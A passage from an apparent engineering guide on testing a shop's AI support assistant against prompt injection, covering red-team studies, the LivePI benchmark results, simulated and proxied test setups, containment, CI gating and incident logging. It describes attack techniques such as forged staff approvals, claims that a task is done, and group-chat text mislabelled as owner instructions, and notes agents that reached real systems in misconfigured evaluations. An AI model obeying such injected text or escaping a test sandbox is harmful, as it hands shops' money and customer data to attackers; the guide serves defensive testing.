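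People think of attacks that a program might not. A former employee of the shop, for example, would know exactly how a real staff note looks. Public contests can also attract far more attackers than the shop could hire. In one such contest, LLMail-Inject, 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks on an email assistant (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026, *IPI-proxy*). Tests by people are harder to repeat, though, and a week with few findings may only mean that the testers were bored or inexperienced.

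People were the stronger attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but GPT-Red did better than people in OpenAI's, so neither people nor programs are reliably stronger. The shop could begin with a fixed set of attacks, since an assistant that fails it needs no further testing for now. If the assistant passes, the next step is an adaptive search. Before raising the refund limit, the shop could also have a human tester who knows the business spend a few days attacking the assistant.

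### When more attacks gave a weaker defense

Vendors sometimes mention thousands of successful attacks that they found and used to harden a model. The main experiment by He and colleagues, from November 2026, gives a reason not to be reassured by that number.

The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Each tool trains a model by trial and error to write injections, rewarding it whenever one works. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on.

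The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The larger collection also produced the weaker defense in two of the three other setups, which used another model or another training method.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, converts the percentages to 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. The intervals for those counts, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. The larger collection also did worse in two other setups, by one task and two tasks. Zorz also notes that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the percentages describe known weak spots.

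He et al. think repetition is part of the explanation. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both tools include a measure to encourage variety, but it is based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

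To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a model sort the attacks by technique and rate how well the techniques in each collection accounted for attacks from other sources. For both tools, the score stopped improving early. Nobody has checked the rating model against human judgments, however, and the researchers don't claim repetition is the only cause.

The paper's own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for attacks that use a new technique. On Qwen3-4B it collected 8,299 attacks, the most of any tool, and the model copies trained on its collections resisted attacks best in all four setups. A large collection therefore isn't harmful in itself, but its size doesn't show how many different attacks it contains.

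The experiment was about training, but the shop faces the same problem when it counts tests. Three hundred emails with reworded staff approvals test only one trick on one path. A grid with tricks as rows and paths as columns would show this. A reviewer would learn more from an empty cell for "false change of policy, in an old ticket" than from the total number of emails.

### LivePI and the difference between channels

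*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) is a benchmark built from a grid of this kind, with seven channels through which attack text can arrive, 12 techniques and five malicious goals. Of the 420 possible combinations, 169 were feasible. The results, published in May 2026, come from running these cases against OpenClaw on a real virtual machine (a rented server that behaves like a separate computer), with working email, chat and web access and a small cryptocurrency wallet.

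| Model | Group chats (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Links to code repositories (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All channels (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

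The channel an attack came through mattered more than the model it targeted. Every attack through a group chat succeeded on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to OpenClaw's code, which passed group messages to the model under the same label as the owner's instructions, so a stranger's messages looked like the owner's. Switching to a better model wouldn't have corrected the label. The shop's assistant could have a similar fault in how it labels old tickets, and only a test that includes the shop's own code would reveal it.

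The totals depend on how many cases each channel contributes. If all five channels counted equally, the total for GPT-5.3-Codex would be 51% instead of 27%. For the same reason, the shop shouldn't pool its chat and email results. With 300 clean runs on each of its four paths, it can claim an upper limit of about 1% for each path. Pooling all 1,200 runs would lower the limit to 0.25%, but that figure would apply only to that mix of paths.

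Small differences between models in the table mean little. On email, Opus 4.6 failed in one case of 50 and Kimi K2.5 in three, and their intervals overlap widely. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they report no intervals or repeated runs, and that four repository cases are too few to give a precise rate. They used GPT-5.3 as the judge and also directly checked sent emails, transactions and changed settings where the goal left such traces.

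The researchers also tested a defense that screens incoming text and checks each tool request, using seven rules written for this setup. With it in place, none of the 169 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex. The formula's upper bound of 1.8% on the success rate doesn't apply here because the researchers tailored the rules to these attacks. They say the result isn't a general safety claim.

### Simulated surroundings and altered web pages

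AgentDojo's simulated accounts are cheaper than LivePI's real ones and can't hurt anybody. The tester can instantly restore the exact starting data and run thousands of cases. Developers can also add their own tools, tasks and attacks, so the shop could build a fifth workplace with order lookups and refunds. But tests there would run a model in AgentDojo's program, without the shop's code for importing email or labelling tickets.

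AgentDojo's tasks are also simpler than much real work. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks, plans that must change along the way, and outside text that contains helpful instructions. The last feature is close to the shop's situation, because customers' emails often ask for exactly what the assistant should do, and an assistant that ignored every such request would be useless.

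Chen and colleagues built IPI-proxy to test agents that browse the web. Many companies let such agents visit only approved sites, so a test can't use pages hosted on an attacker's site. IPI-proxy sits between the agent and the internet. When the agent requests a page from an approved site, the tool fetches the real page, inserts attack text into the copy and passes it to the agent, leaving the site itself unchanged.

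The tester can choose among 820 attack texts from six earlier collections, three ways of hiding them and six positions on the page. A separate program logs any visit to an address that the agent was instructed to contact in an injection, so the tester can observe a sign of success without changing the agent. Chen and colleagues describe the tool but report no attack success rates, so it isn't yet clear how its results would compare with those from simulated pages.

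A test that relies on the log will miss attacks that never contact the attacker's server, such as the lamp refund. The test can also have real effects, because altering the incoming page doesn't stop the agent from acting on the real site, for example by posting a comment or placing an order.

The shop can use the same idea for email, even though its support assistant doesn't browse. It could take real messages, replace the personal details with invented ones, add attack text and feed them through its normal import code. Because these messages would keep their forwarded threads, signatures and typing errors, they would resemble the shop's actual mail more closely than messages a tester made up.

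### Keeping the test contained

A live test sends working attacks to a model that may obey them. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let AI agents reach the systems of real organizations. The shop's test needs barriers that hold even if the model does everything the attack asks:

- **Accounts:** The test assistant has its own passwords and keys, which don't work on the live systems. Its customers are invented, with email addresses on a domain the shop owns, so that a stray reply comes back to the shop.
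- **Money:** The fake payment provider only writes down requests. If a test has to involve real money, the account holds no more than the shop is willing to lose.
- **Network:** The test machine can connect to the model vendor and nothing else. A program on the same machine plays the part of the attacker's server and logs what arrives.
- **Spending:** The test account with the model vendor has a hard limit. An adaptive search with 250 attempts on each of 40 scenarios means up to 10,000 runs, and each run may call the model several times.

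LivePI shows how to contain a test that uses real services. Zhao and colleagues used test accounts for email and chat, fictional personal files that a script rebuilt before each run, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacks tried to transfer 0.0001 SOL (Solana's currency) from the wallet. The researchers left the machine's outgoing connections open. An agent that browses the live web needs many of those connections, but the support assistant doesn't, so the shop has no reason to accept the risk of leaving them open.

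The tester should check the barriers between the test system and the outside world before sending the first attack. An ordinary script on the test machine can try to reach the real payment provider, log in to the live order database and send an email to an outside address. All three attempts should fail, and the tester should record them.

The attack emails also need careful handling after the tests. If a developer copied the test tickets into the live database, perhaps as realistic examples for a demonstration, the assistant could retrieve working injections while helping real customers.

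## Explaining the tests to maintainers and keeping the document current

A developer who has just changed the refund code will probably open the security section to find out which tests to run and what the results mean. That passage should be short. In the shop's document, it could begin like this:

> The mock suite tests the shop's code, with a script in place of the model. The live suite tests that code and the real model together. A passing mock suite is no evidence that the model resists prompt injection, because the suite would also pass if the assistant used a model that obeyed every hidden instruction.

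A table can hold the rest:

| | Mock suite | Live suite |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced parts | The model, payment provider, mail server and customer records | The payment provider, mail server and customer records |
| Command | `make test-mock` | `make test-live`, with the test account's key |
| When it runs | On every change | On the first of each month, before every release, and on any change to the model, the prompt, a tool or a source of text |
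| Time and cost | Two minutes, free | Two hours, about $140 |
| A pass means | The code enforced its limits for the requests and routes tested. | With this model and prompt, attacks like those in the suite succeeded no more often than the shop's limit allows. |
| A failure means | A limit has stopped working, or somebody changed it on purpose. | The model obeys too many attacks, the code let through something it should block, or genuine customers get worse service. |
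| What to do next | Do not merge the change. Fix the code. If the new behavior is deliberate, ask the head of operations to agree to it, then change the test and the risk entry together. | Do not release. Read the failed runs. If customers already use this version, send all refunds to staff. Tell the owner of the risk entry. |

The last row matters most when a developer is in a hurry. If she raises the refund limit to $60, the test that requests $51 fails, and the quickest way to make it pass is to change 51 to 61. According to the table, she should get the new limit approved first.

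Many maintainers will never open the document, but they will see what the test command prints. The mock suite could therefore end with the line "Code limits passed. Model not tested."

### When each suite runs

The live suite has 300 attack messages for each of the four paths and 200 ordinary messages. If each of these 1,400 messages costs 10 cents to test, running the suite costs $140. A team that makes ten changes a day would spend $1,400 a day running it on every change, mostly to test changes that can't affect the model, such as a new color for the chat window. Running the suite once a month would cost $1,680 a year.

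The monthly run is needed because the assistant can change even when the shop's code doesn't. A vendor may update the model or the email detector without changing its name. If a monthly run fails, there may be no code change to reject, and customers are already talking to the weaker assistant. The maintainer's step in the table is therefore to send refund requests to staff.

The code repository can be set to start the other live runs when someone changes the model settings, the prompt, the tool descriptions or the code that fetches text. This misses some changes, such as the checkout box that turns delivery instructions into order notes, which would appear only as an edit to the checkout page. Developers should therefore also state, on the form they fill in for each change, whether it lets anyone new write text that the assistant reads.

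Scheduled runs can also fail to start. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* warns that scheduled runs may be delayed or dropped when the service is busy, especially at the start of an hour. GitHub runs them only from the repository's default branch, and in a public repository it disables them after 60 days without activity. This can stop the monthly test on a finished project that nobody edits, which is the kind of project that depends on it. The shop needs an alert for a missing result as well as for a bad one.

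### How a live test goes missing

Live tests need a key, the password that the shop's code uses to call the model vendor. Developers often set these tests to be skipped when there is no key, so that a colleague without one can still run the rest. If the key on the automated test service expires, the log will show something like "240 passed, 1,400 skipped" next to a green tick. The live command should fail when it has no key, and it should compare the number of completed runs with the number planned.

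A whole job can disappear in the same way. The shop can mark a check as required, which means that nobody can merge a change until the check succeeds. However, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't block the merge, even if it is required. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* distinguishes several cases:

| Why the live test didn't run | What GitHub does |
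|---|---|
| A condition on the job excluded this change. | It reports success, and the change can go in. |
| The job waits for another job, and that one failed. | It skips the live test and may let the change in. |
| A filter on file names excluded the whole workflow (the file that defines the jobs). | It waits for a result that never comes, and blocks the change. |

The second case is easy to overlook. If the job that builds the test database crashes, the live test that depends on it never starts, and the missing result may look like a pass.

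Other services behave differently. CircleCI's *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* explains that the company had planned to report skipped jobs as successes, but decided not to report them at all so that nobody could bypass a required check. This wouldn't help with the expired key, because that job still runs and only its tests are skipped.

The shop can avoid relying on any of these rules by adding one small required job that always runs and looks for the live result:

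```
job "live result":
    if the change touches the model, prompt, tools or sources:
        fail if the live suite didn't start
        fail if it completed fewer than 1,400 runs
        fail if any path is over its limit
    otherwise:
        pass, and print "live suite not needed for this change"
```

On GitHub, this job needs a setting that makes it run even when an earlier job fails.

### Changes from outside contributors

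Suppose a freelancer improves the code that imports email. She works in a fork, a copy of the repository under her own account, and proposes the change from there. GitHub doesn't pass the shop's keys to tests that start from a fork, because the proposed code could send the keys to its author. The live test therefore can't run, even though this kind of change needs one.

The same restriction applies to Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to software libraries, so an update to the library that sends requests to the model could be merged without a live test. GitHub lets the owner store separate keys for Dependabot's changes. If the shop uses one, it should belong to the test account with the hard spending limit, since the new version of the library will have access to the key.

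GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger runs a job with access to the repository's keys even when the change comes from a fork. This is safe as long as the job runs only the shop's own code. If the job fetches and runs the contributor's code, that code can access everything the job can. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and says it has caused several supply-chain incidents, in which attackers reach a program's users by tampering with something the program is built from.

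Since 18 June 2026, the newest version of GitHub's standard tool for fetching code has blocked the common forms of this mistake by default, and GitHub planned to extend the protection to older supported versions in July. GitHub's *Securely using pull request target* lists fetching the code with other commands as one way to bypass the tool. It also notes that any trigger with access to keys is exposed if it runs untrusted code, including one started by a comment.

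A safer method is for an employee to read the freelancer's change, copy it to a branch in the shop's own repository and run the live suite there. Reading the change first matters because unread code on the shop's branch would get the same access as it would through the shortcut. 2i2c's *TIL*, a note by a non-profit that runs computing services for researchers, reports that reopening a change from such a branch worked immediately. It calls the method unsustainable for open-source projects that depend on outside contributors, but a shop with one freelancer can manage it.

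### Hard gate, threshold or report

A hard gate blocks a change after a single failure. It suits the mock suite, whose results rarely vary between runs.

It is a poor way to count how often a model obeys an attack. The table shows how often one path would pass a test of 300 attack messages if the shop allows no successful attacks, and if it allows six.

| True success rate | Passes with none allowed | Passes with up to six allowed |
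|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Practically always |
| 1% | 5% | 97% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% |
| 4% | Practically never | 4% |

If the head of operations has accepted an attack success rate of about 1% and the test uses 300 genuinely different attacks, a hard gate that fails the assistant after any successful attack would reject an acceptable assistant 19 times out of 20. The team would soon learn to ignore it. Allowing up to six successful attacks would pass that assistant nearly every time and usually stop one with a 4% rate, although it couldn't reliably tell 1% from 2%.

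Testing four paths gives four chances of a false alarm. If every path had a true rate of 1%, at least one would exceed the limit in about one full run in eight. The shop can decide beforehand to send 300 new messages down any path that exceeds the limit and judge all 600 against a second limit.

Some results in the live suite still need a hard gate. The code forbids an automatic refund of $51, so no model output should be able to produce one. A single such refund in 1,400 runs means the code is broken, however few attacks succeeded overall.

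VentureBeat advises companies to run their own injection test before releasing any agent, set a threshold and block any agent that exceeds it. This is sound advice as long as the person under pressure to release can't raise the threshold. At the shop, the head of operations should be responsible for the threshold, and any release that goes ahead despite a failed test should be recorded with that person's name and a reason. An urgent fix might justify such a release, for instance if the old version leaks customers' addresses.

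A report without a gate suits adaptive searches and human testers. Their results depend so much on the attacker that a fixed limit would mean little, and a new test has no earlier results to base a limit on. People can ignore a report, though, so somebody has to sign that they read it.

### Rerunning a random failure

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes fails for no good reason, and many test tools can rerun a failed test automatically. In live injection testing, these reruns can hide the weakness the test is meant to find.

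Suppose one attack email leads to a refund in 30% of runs. With two automatic reruns, the test fails only if the attack succeeds three times in a row, so it passes 97.3% of the time. A customer who sends the same email three times has a 66% chance of at least one refund.

Rerunning a test is reasonable when the vendor's service times out, because the model never responded to the attack. The test program should record the timed-out run as invalid and replace it. If the program only checks whether the payments list is empty, it will count the timeout as a successful defense, because no refund was requested. Every run in which the model answered should stay in the count.

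### Linking each risk to its tests

A risk entry makes claims about what the code prevents and how often the model can be misled. A reader should be able to see which of those claims somebody has tested. This table shows the shop's position on 2 December 2026, after a first live run that covered only email:

| Risk | Mock test and last result | Live test and last result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small refunds, by email | Daily cap: passed 2 December, version 3.2 | 0 of 300 attacks succeeded, 1 December, Claude Opus 5 |
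| Repeated small refunds, by chat | Daily cap: passed 2 December, version 3.2 | Never run |
| Leaked order data | The lookup returns only the customer's own orders: no test written | Never run |
| Misleading replies | None, because no code checks the wording | Never run |

The third row is the most useful because it shows that nobody has tested the order lookup, even though the control entry may describe it without caveats and the code may well be correct. "Never run" is better than an empty cell, which could mean that somebody forgot to fill it in.

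Nobody should maintain these dates by hand. If each test carries the name of its risk entry, a script can build the table from the saved results. The script should mark a live result as out of date when the model, prompt or list of tools differs from the one tested. If the shop switched to Opus 5.5 on 3 December, the script would immediately mark the table's only live figure as out of date.

GitHub archives the data from its checks after 400 days and deletes it ten days later, so the test results need to be stored somewhere permanent. A small file in the repository can keep the date, version, model and counts for as long as the shop needs them. It shouldn't contain the attack messages.

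### Events that force a revision

The shop should revise the document after events such as a major change, because an annual review alone would leave it wrong for months. The annual review should only catch what those revisions missed.

| Event | What to revise | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the current one | Success rates in the risk entries, and any control that the vendor supplies | Live suite |
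| The vendor retires the model | The same, plus any backup model | Live suite on the replacement, before the switch-off date |
| New tool, or wider rights for an old one | Powers and worst outcome in every path that reaches it | New mock tests for its limits, then the live suite |
| New source of text, or a new writer for an old source | The path table and the data-flow diagram | Tests of what reaches the model, then live attacks on that path |
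| Edited prompt | Controls that depend on its wording | Live suite |
| Changed refund limit, daily cap or Monday check | Worst loss | Mock suite, if code enforces the change |
| Incident or near miss | The path, the control that failed and the likelihood | A new case in each suite that can reproduce it |
| A vendor drops or changes a published test | The evidence in the risk entry | Nothing, unless that figure was the only evidence |

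One change can belong in several rows. For example, the delivery company's tracking tool would be both a new tool and a new source of text. A near miss might be a forged approval that an employee spots in the refund queue and rejects. The shop loses nothing, but the detector failed to flag the message and the model treated it as genuine.

The shop doesn't control when its model is retired. If the team starts testing the replacement in the last week and it does badly, the team has to choose between using it anyway and having no assistant. Some applications also switch to a backup model when the main one is overloaded. The backup needs its own live test result, since an attack can reach it during busy periods.

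### Why a new model is on the list

Newer models usually resist injection better, but an upgrade can also weaken resistance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a robustness score for connectors, which link a model to outside services, of 0.998 for GPT-5.4 and 0.963 for GPT-5.5. The test hides known attacks in a tool's output, and the share that worked rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat, which reported the drop, said OpenAI didn't present it as a regression.

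OpenAI doesn't state how many attacks the test contains. If the score is a simple share, 0.998 requires at least about 400 attacks, since one failure among fewer would give a lower score. With 400 attacks, failures would have risen from one to about 15. Chance is unlikely to explain that increase unless many of the attacks were near copies of each other.

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1.000 on the connector test. OpenAI says that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those published earlier, but it doesn't explain this change. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical in both cards, so the test may have stayed the same while GPT-5.5 changed, or OpenAI may have copied the old figures. GPT-5.5's score on a test of conversations about mental health fell from 0.981 to 0.820.

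A shop that wrote "GPT-5.5" in its risk entry in April might have been using a noticeably different model by July. If the vendor offers a dated model name that stays fixed, using it means that someone at the shop has to make each update, rather than the vendor making it silently, and that change triggers the live suite.

The score of 0.998 may also have meant little in the first place. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called it too high for a realistic test, and OpenAI's later results support him. In July OpenAI added a test with stronger attacks on web search and on the requests that models send to tools. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.697 on it, and Terra, the highest-scoring GPT-5.6 model, scored 0.946. GPT-5.5 has no score on this test.

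In September, OpenAI dropped both tests from its system card for GPT-6 Astra because nearly all recent models score close to the maximum, so the tests can no longer distinguish between them. It now relies on attacks by GPT-Red instead. This is reasonable, but if a risk entry cites 0.998, no later model will have a comparable figure. The shop can avoid this problem in its own live suite by keeping some of the old messages when it adds new ones.

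Like OpenAI, Anthropic has released a newer model that did worse on a test. VentureBeat notes that attackers had more success against Claude Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7 in coding tasks, as Anthropic stated in its system card. None of these tests used the shop's tools, but they show that the shop can't assume a newer model will do better.

### Learning from an incident

Suppose the Monday check finds six refunds for lamps that nobody returned. The payment records show where the money went, but not how the attacker got it. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. TechRepublic adds authorization decisions, the resources that the agent accessed and unusual sequences of privileged actions. For each message, the shop would need:

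- the complete input as the model received it, with the labels and the origin of every passage;
- the exact versions of the model, prompt and code;
- every tool request, with its arguments;
- what the code decided about each request, and which rule it applied;
- the reply, and the name of any employee who approved a refund.

The first item shows whether the forged note came from the new email or from an old ticket that the code retrieved. Without it, the team might block the sender but leave his text in the ticket archive, where the code can retrieve it again.

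David C also points out that attackers probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool requests can give early warning. The shop could send an alert when the code rejects three requests from one customer in a day. This would catch someone who tries for $500 before settling for $50. It would miss an attacker who asked for $48 from the start, because the code would not reject that request, and it would miss failed attempts in which the model never requested a refund. A daily count of refunds without a matching return would catch successful thefts by either attacker.

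Access to these logs should be as restricted as access to the recorded responses, and the assistant should not have access to them. Employees should be careful about asking another AI tool to summarize the logs, since the hidden text could mislead that tool too. The shop might delete full inputs after 90 days and keep the tool requests and decisions longer. It could still trace an attack that started from a four-month-old ticket, because the input that triggered the refund is recent.

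Once the team has found the email, it can replay the message many times in the sandbox to measure how often the attack works, then add the case to the live suite and the model's recorded response to the mock suite. The team should also replace "somebody will probably try within a year" in the document with "somebody took $288 in November" and, if the detector gave the email a low score, record that in the detector's entry.

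Readers who relied on the old text need to know what changed. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September and had added six dated notes to its change log by 29 September. In one, OpenAI explained that it had corrected some health scores because it had misconfigured the test. The shop can keep a similar log at the top of its security section, with entries such as "12 January 2027: corrected the email result of 1 December from 0 of 300 to 0 of 260. The vendor's service had returned an error in 40 runs, which the test program had counted as resisted attacks. The upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.1%."
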